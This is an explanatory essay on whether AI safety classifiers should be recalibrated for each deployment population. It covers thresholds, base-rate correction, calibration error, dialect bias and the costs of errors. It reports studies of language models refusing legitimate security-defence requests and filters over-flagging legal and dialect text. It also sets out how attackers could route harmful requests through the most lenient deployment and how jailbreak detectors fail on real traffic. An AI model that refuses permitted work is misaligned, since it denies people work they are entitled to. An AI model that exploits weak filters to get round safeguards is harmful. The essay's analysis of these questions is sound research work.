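# Should safety classifiers be recalibrated for each deployment population?

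## What a threshold does and what local recalibration changes

A safety classifier is a model that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, for harm. Depending on the score, the system passes the text, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Companies run these classifiers alongside their main models because the main models do not reliably refuse harmful requests. The provider is the company that builds the classifier and offers it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the AI system in front of its own users. One provider's classifier may be used in a homework helper for teenagers, a bank's help desk and a tool for security engineers. Each of these systems has its own deployment population, meaning the users and requests it receives.

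A setting that works for the bank can constantly block the security engineers and still pass material that the homework helper should stop. Some people argue for local recalibration, in which each deployer uses a sample of its own traffic to adjust the cut-off, or the mapping from scores to probabilities, without changing the underlying classifier. Hospitals have recalibrated models that predict illness or death this way for decades. Others want one classifier with one setting everywhere, because a filter also protects people who never use the deployer's product and have no say in how the filter is set. A third camp would allow local changes within limits set by the provider or a regulator. Much of this disagreement depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

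### From text to score to decision

Iris Content Guard, a classifier that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has the usual design. It reads a conversation and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*). Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the system blocks or flags the conversation. The default is 0.5 in every category, but Ovalle and colleagues call that "a starting point" and tell teams to choose thresholds using labelled samples of their own conversations.

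Other classifiers are language models that write out a verdict, and there the score takes one more step. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take it from the first word of the verdict. Before the model writes that word it gives each candidate a number z, and the two numbers convert into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The system blocks when this probability reaches the threshold. In Wang and Li's platform, a deployer can send a different threshold and a different list of forbidden categories with each request.

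Local recalibration requires a classifier with graded scores, which some guards don't provide. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gives its verdict in words and has just two modes, strict and loose, which differ in how they treat "controversial" text. Guards that reason at length before answering have a related problem, since their probabilities cluster near zero and one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. When limited to flagging only 1% of harmless items, that guard kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful ones.

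A classifier's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. At a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless items, Iris Content Guard flags 78.6% of the harmful requests on Reflection's own benchmark. Error rates also vary widely between classifiers. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested several open models on the same items and found that one flagged 85% of the benign content and another missed 54% of the harmful content.

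A classifier ranks well if harmful items mostly score above harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 20% of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. A classifier can have either property without the other. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) mentions a forecaster who gives every case the average risk and is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the opposite failure, good ranking with unreliable probabilities, in some of the strongest guard models.

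### Who bears the harm

From here on, "content filter" means a safety classifier for material such as hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, where the harm falls mostly on the deployer's own users. A misuse classifier detects help with serious crime, cyberattacks or weapons, where the harm falls mostly on people outside the deployment. The distinction is rough, since most people would expect a content filter to cover sexual material about children, which harms children who have never used the product.

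The difference lies in who bears the consequences of a miss, and the software may not reflect it. Iris Content Guard, for example, scores child safety, chemical weapons and cyber offence in the same pass. A shared threshold doesn't give equal protection across such categories, either. At the 5% limit just mentioned, Iris Content Guard finds 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, well under its overall figure. By contrast, *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that OpenAI's omni-moderation model did better on weapons in tests of AI answers, detecting 88% of the harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but 68% of the sexual ones.

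Over-blocking by either a content filter or a misuse classifier hurts the deployer, because frustrated users complain or leave. If a content filter lets through too much abuse, the deployer's own users see it and the deployer eventually hears about it. But if a misuse classifier lets through help with malware, the victims and the deployer probably never learn which chatbot was involved. A deployer tuning a misuse classifier therefore gets plenty of feedback about over-blocking and almost none about misses.

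### One classifier in two populations

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Two deployers each run a million requests through it. They differ only in the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful.

| Per million requests | 1 harmful in 10,000 | 1 harmful in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 18,000 |
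| Harmful and missed | 10 | 2,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,999 | 9,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 65% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. About two in three flags are correct where harm is common, but more than 99 in 100 fall on harmless requests where harm is rare, even though the classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in both settings. A reviewer who saw only the flags from the low-harm deployment would reasonably conclude that the filter is broken.

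### Costs, base rates and the cut-off

Where should the threshold go, then? The standard answer comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the usual derivation. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of passing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

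p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for the probability of harm is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The system should therefore block a request even if it is 98% likely to be innocent. Banks do the same thing, and Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though it is most likely legitimate.

The rule needs a real probability, and a score that was a real probability in one population stops being one when the base rate changes. The repair is a piece of Bayes' rule. Write logit p for the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If π is the base rate in the old population and π′ the base rate in the new one, then

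logit p′ = logit p + logit π′ − logit π

Correcting a two-class classifier for a new base rate moves every score by the same amount on the logit scale. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same correction for any number of classes, and it requires no retraining. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

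Suppose a classifier's scores are correct for an even mix of harmful and harmless text, and it gives a request a score of 0.9. For a deployer who receives 1 harmful request in 50, the corrected probability that this request is harmful is about 15%. For a deployer who receives 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.09%. With a cut-off of 1%, the first deployer blocks the request and the second allows the same request through.

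The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a text is among harmful requests than among harmless ones, so it measures the evidence in the text itself, apart from the base rate. To reach a 0.01 probability of being harmful, a request needs a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 where 1 request in 50 is harmful, and about 101 where 1 in 10,000 is. The first deployer should therefore block even some requests that look slightly more like harmless traffic than harmful traffic, while the second should require a likelihood ratio about two hundred times higher before blocking. On the scores of the evenly trained classifier, these ratios correspond to thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.99.

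A locally optimal filter is therefore most lenient where harmful requests are rarest. In the table, with the same costs per error, the deployer with 100 harmful requests per million has a total cost of 10,989, made up of 9,999 for false alarms and 990 for its ten misses. Switching the filter off would lower the total to 9,900. A higher threshold might do better than either, but by its own cost calculation this deployer is right to object to the threshold it was given. Hu's comparison of open models shows the same pattern. When harmful content makes up 5% of traffic or less, a model that misses more than half of it has the lowest expected cost, because it raises few false alarms.

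The calculation is correct, but two of its inputs are questionable. One is the base rate, which it treats as fixed, although attackers can move to whichever deployment is lax. The other is C_FN, because the formula leaves open whose costs to include. A deployer that counts only a tenth of the harm to outsiders would enter 9.9 instead of 99, raising its cut-off from 1% to about 9%. A deployer has some reason to get C_FN right for a content filter, because the harm falls on its own customers, but much less reason for a misuse classifier.

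The theoretical threshold is also only as reliable as the classifier's probability estimates. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of machine-learning lecture slides, recommends trying many thresholds on validation data and keeping the one with the lowest measured cost. In the slides' credit application example, the best measured threshold was far from the theoretical one.

### Three ways in which populations differ

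Elkan states outright that the base-rate correction assumes only the base rate has changed. Harmful requests must look the same in both populations, and so must harmless ones. Flores and colleagues argue that this holds in many clinical settings, because the disease produces the findings and only its prevalence varies from place to place. The same assumption underlies the table above, which gives both deployers a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

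Populations also differ in wording, and harmless requests in one place can resemble harmful requests in another. A security engineer who asks for code that exploits a known flaw is often testing an employer's system. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a related case called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label, given the input, does not. An ideal classifier would need no correction for this, but a real one can do worse on kinds of input that were rare in its training data. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that abusive-language classifiers over-predict toxicity in dialect and in text that mentions identity groups. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, using a threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. The same threshold flagged more than 5% of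 real users' prompts, which scored higher. Resetting it on real traffic brought the false-positive rate back towards the target but left detection uneven across types of attack.

Finally, deployers can differ in what they count as harmful. Wang and Li imagine a creative-writing platform that switches off its filter for political content and a financial institution that cares most about leaked data and fraudulent advice. These two deployers could receive identical text and want it classified differently. It is hard to say how often policies conflict in practice, but when Ovalle and colleagues ran two AI judges over ten public test sets, both judges found that the original label contradicted Reflection's policy for about 16% of the items.

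The correction adjusts for the difference in base rates but not for the other two differences. If two texts both score 0.6, and local rules forbid one and allow the other, no formula that uses only the score can separate them.

A deployer cannot easily tell from raw traffic which difference it is looking at. Saerens and colleagues estimate the new base rate without any labels. Their procedure starts from the old base rate, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. It did fairly well on artificial data. When a network trained on an even mix was applied to a test set in which the true share was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and correct classifications rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. But 10% is far higher than one in ten thousand, so this result may not carry over to such a low base rate. The input scores also matter. Classifiers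 are often overconfident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that they need calibrating first. A more serious problem is that the procedure treats any general rise in scores as a rise in harm. If it is applied to the security engineers, whose innocent requests score high, it will tend to count many of those requests as harmful and push their scores up further.

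### The ladder of local changes

Deployers can intervene at several depths, and people on both sides of the debate tend to say "recalibration" for all of them.

Moving the threshold is the shallowest change, but it can matter a good deal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and two of the guards had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1, far below the customary 0.5. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single figure.

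The deployer can also adjust the intercept by adding a constant to every score on the logit scale. The base-rate correction does this with a constant calculated from two known base rates. Medical statisticians more often estimate the constant from local outcomes, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* does for stroke patients. If a system only compares scores with a fixed cut-off, adding a constant is equivalent to moving the threshold. Adjusting the intercept is useful when people read the probabilities, or when the consequences of an error vary from case to case.

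A deployer can also change the slope, multiplying every logit by one number as well as adding another. This corrects scores that are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a near-certain complication for a group of patients of whom 75% have one. Temperature scaling, a common fix for language models, changes only the slope, by dividing every logit by one fitted number, the temperature. Hu found that it cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. The algebra predicts this for a cut-off of 0.5, where the logit is zero and stays zero when divided. At a cut-off of 0.01, decisions do change. A temperature of 2 raises a score of 0.001 to about 0.03, so a request that used to pass now exceeds the cut-off.

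As long as the slope stays positive, none of these changes alters how a classifier ranks items, so none improves the AUROC. They only move the cutoff. A deployer whose users write in a dialect that the classifier misjudges can use them only to trade false positives against false negatives.

To change the order of the scores, the deployer has to change how the model produces them. Some newer guards follow a policy that the deployer writes in the prompt, but Iris Content Guard learned its policy in training and doesn't take a written one. A written policy is the natural tool when populations disagree about what is harmful. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged but can shift every score by amounts that no formula predicts. When Hu reworded the instructions to four models, the balance between false alarms and misses kept its direction in 11 of 12 cases, but swapping the letters for "flag"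 and "do not flag" reversed it in four.

Refitting changes the classifier most, because the deployer re-estimates some or all of the model's own parameters on local data. Xin and colleagues froze most of a toxicity classifier and trained a small add-on, using examples chosen because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. Sensitivity rose from 71% to 85% on a collection of hate speech unlike the original training data.

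More extensive updates need more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* attributes the larger samples needed for refitting to the larger number of parameters it has to estimate. Some medical researchers therefore test whether refitting is justified. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, a study of heart-valve patients in the Netherlands, used a series of statistical tests to choose between no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and revised coefficients. It revised the coefficients only if there was enough evidence that they really differed. A hospital can run such tests because it eventually learns which patients died. A deployer with 1 harmful request in 10,000 could label 10,000 random requests by hand and expect to find only one that was harmful. The sample would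 be ample for estimating the false-positive rate, but one harmful request is far too few to estimate sensitivity.

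## The case for recalibrating in each deployment

Supporters of local recalibration point out that a provider chooses a classifier's threshold using one collection of text. When the classifier is applied to requests from a different population, the same threshold blocks a different share of the harmless requests and catches a different share of the harmful ones. A deployer that keeps the default threshold is therefore still choosing an error rate for its users, without having checked what that rate is.

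Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that safety for language models has no agreed formal definition, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the installed classifier flags. A deployer, such as a bank or a school, that installs a classifier unchanged also adopts the policy its builders trained into it, whether or not that policy suits the deployer.

### A 5% budget on real traffic

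*Beyond AUROC* provides figures for the first part of this argument from experiments on detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Its 5% thresholds were set on 200 curated instructions from a collection called Dolly. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four chat models it was monitoring. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5%.

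The researchers checked two more ordinary explanations. A threshold based on only 200 prompts will be somewhat off by chance, but chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher than that. Some of the "harmless" real prompts might also have been jailbreak attempts, but removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of one made little difference.

Resetting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat lowered its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell as well. When MTK monitored the chat model Llama-2, its average detection rate over twelve types of attack dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old threshold had reached 96.5% while flagging 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts, far above a 5% false-positive budget. A deployer who sees both pairs of numbers might well decide that 5% is too strict, and supporters of local recalibration would say that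 nobody can make that decision sensibly from the Dolly figures.

In the same experiment, thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, in both directions, than they did from Dolly, although neither transfer was exact. A provider might therefore remove a good part of the error for every deployment at once by calibrating on real chatbot traffic instead of curated prompts, which would weaken the case for recalibrating in each one.

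### Scores that change their meaning

Thresholds fail to carry over partly because the scores themselves mean different things in different places. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. They measured the expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. The calculation sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

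ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Liu and colleagues describe anything above 10% as poor calibration. The best average on user prompts was 14.4%, from a model called WildGuard, and the best on chatbot answers was 11.4%.

The variation behind these averages matters more to the case for local recalibration than the averages themselves. The original Llama Guard, from Meta, had an error of 9.0% on a moderation test set from OpenAI and 68.1% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the text. For Llama Guard 2, it was 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Replacing the main model in a deployment may therefore change what the filter's scores mean, even if the filter stays the same.

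High accuracy doesn't rule out poor calibration. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. That F1 score means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence alone can't explain the calibration error. WildGuard must also have given too little confidence to many correct verdicts. A deployer that raised its threshold on such traffic could lose many correct flags, and the F1 score wouldn't have revealed that risk.

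Liu and colleagues also tried three cheap repairs, and the results are less encouraging for people who want to recalibrate:

- They fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and used it everywhere. This cut WildGuard's average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. It helped most models more on answers, but it made the best-calibrated one worse.
- Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and treats any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias to remove. It lowered the average error on prompts for most of the models and raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.
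- Batch calibration estimates the bias from unlabelled text in the target population, which is the nearest of the three to what a deployer without labels could do. On a test set made up entirely of harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%.

The last failure occurs because batch calibration treats a high average score as a fault in the classifier, and corrects for it even when the population really is full of harmful requests. Labelled local data would avoid this mistake. But the main comparison used a temperature fitted elsewhere, so it is better evidence of how poorly scores transfer than of how well local recalibration would work. Hospitals have more experience with local recalibration and have had some success with it.

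### Filters trained for Singapore

Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, borrows heavily from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. One of its slurs for Indian nationals is "ceca", from the initials of a trade agreement with India. A filter trained mostly on American text is unlikely to recognize it. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a classifier for Singlish at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They collected 138,000 comments from local forums and had three language models label them, using harm categories based partly on Singapore's codes of practice. They then trained a simple regression model on the output of a general embedding model, which turns each comment into a list of numbers.

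Foo and Khoo compared the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. On Singlish, LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's moderation service 0.675, Jigsaw's Perspective 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459. Because the measure covers every threshold, none of the general services could have closed the gap by moving its threshold.

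The comparison probably makes LionGuard look somewhat better than it is, because the same three language models labelled both its training data and its test data. Foo and Khoo checked the labels with 95 crowd workers. Three workers judged each comment, and they were unanimous on whether it was safe only 52.9% of the time. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the two groups agreed on 94.1% of comments. The labels therefore look sound in clear cases, but their accuracy in unclear cases is hard to judge.

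The successor, LionGuard 2 (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), runs on the Singapore government's own AI platform. It feeds OpenAI's embeddings into a small network with outputs for six categories of harm and one overall verdict. The training set has only 26,207 texts, and retraining takes under two minutes. On a Singlish benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1%, against 69.6% for Amazon's filter and 64.0% for OpenAI's. But Google's filter scored higher on the Tamil part of the benchmark, 73.4% to 66.6%, and OpenAI's scored higher on a general English test set, 77.1% to 70.5%.

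Unlike the first comparison, this one used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every system, so thresholds may account for some of the gap. SEA-SafeguardBench found that two guards did best near 0.1 on Southeast Asian text. In Foo and Khoo's results at 0.5, OpenAI's service had a higher positive predictive value on Singlish than LionGuard (0.74 against 0.63) but a much lower sensitivity (0.56 against 0.81), as one would expect if the threshold were too high for the population.

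Most of the benefit seems to come from local examples. Tan and colleagues' design had an average F1 score of 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English data, and 81.5% when trained on both. They also refitted Llama Guard 3 on Singlish, which raised its score on the Singlish benchmark from 55.2% to 89.8%. These results are good evidence that populations differ and that local data helps. But they all come from local training, which goes well beyond recalibration, so they don't show that a deployer can get the same benefit by adjusting a threshold.

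### Correcting verdicts against a local policy

Sandoval and Topcu try for something in between. Their method leaves the classifier as it is and adds a small layer that estimates when its verdict breaks the deployer's own policy. It works like this:

1. The deployer labels a set of examples according to its written policy. People can do this, or a language model that applies the policy.
2. The classifier runs on every example, and the deployer saves both the verdict and the classifier's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers from which the classifier computes the verdict.
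3. The deployer sorts the examples by verdict and trains a separate probe, a simple logistic regression, for each group. From the internal state, each probe learns to predict whether the verdict disagrees with the policy.
4. A further fit calibrates each probe, so that its output is a usable probability of error.
5. In operation, each new item goes to the probe for the verdict it received. If the verdict is more likely than not to break the policy, the system flips it.

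The method uses a separate probe for each verdict because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes agreed with the policy better than one shared probe did in all 60 paired comparisons. The classifiers are general language models specialised for safety, and Sandoval and Topcu argue that the method works because the models' internal states still contain features relevant to other policies, even where those features don't affect the verdict.

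They tested three classifiers on two English datasets, with a small OpenAI model applying the policy.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with policy | Missed harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
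| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six cases. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed, while changes in over-blocking ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. Beaver's improvement seems to come partly from making a lenient filter stricter, which a lower threshold could also do. The WildGuard results are more interesting because over-blocking fell while the system caught some of the harmful items it had missed.

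However, the "caught" column leaves out harmful items that the classifier had correctly blocked and the new layer then released. On PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard's agreement rose by 2.6 points. If about half the items in that dataset were harmless, the drop in over-blocking would account for the whole gain, and the share of harmful items caught overall would have barely changed.

A harder test used a rule that two of the classifiers had never learned. It counted an assistant agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, those two classifiers' detection rate was about 12 points lower for this rule than for the rules they had learned. The added layer reduced the gap to 1.8 points. This is probably the best evidence here that a deployer can adapt a fixed classifier to a local policy.

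The full method needs access to the classifier's internals. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's score, agreement stayed within about 5 points of the full method, but the probes caught fewer missed items in every test. Harmful items that get through often have confident "safe" scores, and recalibrating those scores doesn't reveal that they are wrong. A deployer that uses its filter through a commercial interface sees at most a score, so it can use only the score-only version.

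In these tests, a judging model's decisions also defined the policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against the datasets' human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six cases. When they tested repairs after the traffic had changed, a typical repair took 600 labels. But their monitor typically raised the alarm when about 11.5% of the traffic came from a new category of harm. Where harmful requests are very rare, 600 random labels would seldom include one.

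### Who gets the false alarms

Supporters also argue for recalibration on grounds of fairness. Filters block harmless requests from some groups of users more often than from others. Studies from 2017 and 2019 found that text moderation classifiers tended to label African American English as offensive, and the problem has persisted in newer systems.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in five dialects of English, then compared how the filters treated each version. The open filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A prompt describing a black and white photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American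 English. Adding random typos to the standard prompts hardly changed the false-positive rate, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the difference.

The pattern varied by filter and dialect. NSFW-T treated Indian English about the same as standard English and flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, compared with 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Deployers serving different communities could therefore need corrections in opposite directions, and they won't know which without measuring. The dialect prompts were machine-generated and no native speakers checked them, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

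Whether a new threshold would help also depends on the dialect. For African American English, NSFW-T flagged about 17 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and about 16 points more of the harmful ones. Scores had risen for both kinds of prompt, and a higher threshold might undo much of that. For Chicano English, the filter flagged 28 points more of the harmless prompts but less than 5 points more of the harmful ones. It had become worse at telling the two apart, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

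Some professions have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but language models refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. The refusals came from 2024 chat models with no separate classifier or adjustable threshold, so they are only indirect evidence about filters. But the cause is probably the same for filters, because defenders and attackers use much the same words.

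Users couldn't avoid refusals by explaining that they had permission. Requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements from the refused requests, the rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some caution about these statements is reasonable, because anyone can claim to have permission. But a security company that gives accounts only to its own staff knows who is asking, which the classifier can't tell from the text. That knowledge justifies assuming a lower base rate of harm.

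*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by five properties, including how often legitimate users would be expected to make it. This allows for something like recalibration in each deployment, because that frequency clearly differs between a security company and a homework helper.

Filters can also wrongly flag ordinary legal work. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a set of test items built around the California Bar. Llama Guard 2 flagged 89.6% of the harmless items, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 60.4%, and Amazon's filter flagged 11.3%. Several others flagged none, but a filter that never flags legal material would get the same result. Clinicians who ask about lethal doses or self-harm seem likely to face much the same problem as lawyers and security staff.

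### Groups inside one deployment

Critics of the fairness argument rightly point out that a threshold set for one deployment is still based on an average over everyone in it. Suppose that 90% of a deployer's harmless requests are in standard English and 10% are in Chicano English. A threshold that flags 3% of the first group and 23% of the second has an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The deployer would meet a 5% target, but the Chicano English requests would still be wrongly flagged more than seven times as often as the standard English ones. If most complaints come from the larger group, recalibration could even make things worse for the smaller one.

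The argument for local thresholds also supports separate settings within a deployment, for groups of users or at least for kinds of text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) shows that separating kinds of text can work technically. Its detector learns only from safe examples, which it sorts into clusters according to activity inside a language model. It then flags new text that lies far from the centre of the nearest cluster. However, on two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data, the false-positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the language model.

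Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores in each cluster with a separate multiplier and constant, which they fitted using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. The false-positive rate on the new text fell to at most 4.1%, and the AUROC rose from 0.27–0.75 to at least 0.96. This improvement was possible because separate adjustments, unlike a single adjustment for all scores, can change the order of the scores.

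The clusters in that experiment came from the text, and Chen and colleagues did not test dialects or professions. To equalise false alarms between groups of people, a deployer would have to know each user's group or guess it from their writing. Many deployers don't have that information, and many users would object to the guessing. Two users could also get different answers to the same request.

A simpler remedy may work for dialects. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When just 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the average difference fell to about 0.1 points. The test prompts came from the same machine-generated collection as the training prompts, so real users would probably see a smaller improvement. But a provider could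 make this fix once, for every deployment. It would have to seek out dialect examples, because African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

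## The case for one classifier and one threshold everywhere

People who want the same setting everywhere can accept nearly all of this evidence, including that populations differ and that local data would reduce the errors a deployer sees. They object to letting the deployer decide, because some of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. This argument is strongest for misuse classifiers and weak for a filter on swearing.

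### Private and social costs

The cost rule sets the cut-off at C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), so the cut-off depends on whose costs are used. Suppose a missed harmful request costs society 999 units and a false alarm costs it 1. The deployer might bear only 9 of the 999 units, through bad publicity or a small risk of a lawsuit. It may also lose more from a false alarm than society does, because a blocked customer who moves to a competitor still gets an answer, but the deployer loses that customer's future business, worth perhaps 3 units.

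| Costs counted | False alarm | Miss | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs to society | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Deployer's share of the harm | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Deployer's share, with lost customers | 3 | 9 | 25% |

If a request has a 5% chance of being harmful, passing it causes society an expected loss of about 50 units, while blocking it causes an expected loss of less than 1. For the deployer in the last row, the expected loss is 0.45 from passing and 2.85 from blocking, so it passes the request. More accurate scores don't help here, because a deployer with perfectly calibrated probabilities would still apply the 25% cut-off, only more precisely.

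A deployer that voluntarily used the 0.1% cut-off would lose customers to less careful competitors, and the dangerous requests could move with them. If every deployer has the same filter, none can win business by loosening it. Legal liability could raise the deployer's 9 units towards 999, but only where someone traces the harm back to the deployment.

A provider has private interests too. It loses customers when its filters over-block, and it doesn't suffer all the harm from an attack. But it takes some of the blame for misses in every deployment, so it probably counts more of the harm than any single deployer does. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this trade-off. The company released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology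 could be catastrophic. Some weeks later it rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the filter.

Supporters of uniformity can point out that, in this episode, Anthropic reduced false alarms for all its customers at once, without any deployer changing a threshold. It also made each false alarm less harmful by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered. If the weaker model's answer keeps nine-tenths of the value, C_FP in the first row of the table falls from 1 to 0.1, and the best cut-off falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A provider with several models can therefore justify a stricter filter than a deployer whose only alternative is a refusal.

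The episode also shows a drawback of a uniform filter. After the update, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the announcement, Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in triggers but not for misses, offering only the assurance that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content.

### The weakest deployment

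Suppose 100 deployments receive the same kind of harmful request. The filter misses 5% of these requests in 99 of the deployments and 40% in the last. The average miss rate is (99 × 5% + 40%) / 100, or 5.35%, so anyone monitoring the average would see almost the same number as if all 100 missed 5%. But someone who can choose where to send a harmful request can pick the deployment where the filter misses 40%.

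The difference matters more when a project needs many answers. Anthropic expects a would-be weapon builder without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If such a person needs 30 answers and attempts succeed independently, a 5% miss rate means about 600 attempts, 570 of them flagged. At a 40% miss rate, the person needs about 75 attempts, 45 of them flagged. The lax deployment therefore saves the person a lot of work and gives the provider far fewer chances to notice and ban the account.

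Some people are determined to misuse AI. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) covers attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance as well as the research in its title. But the 40% figure assumes these people can find the weak deployment and get into it. A tool open only to a security company's own staff is much harder to exploit than a public chatbot with the same threshold.

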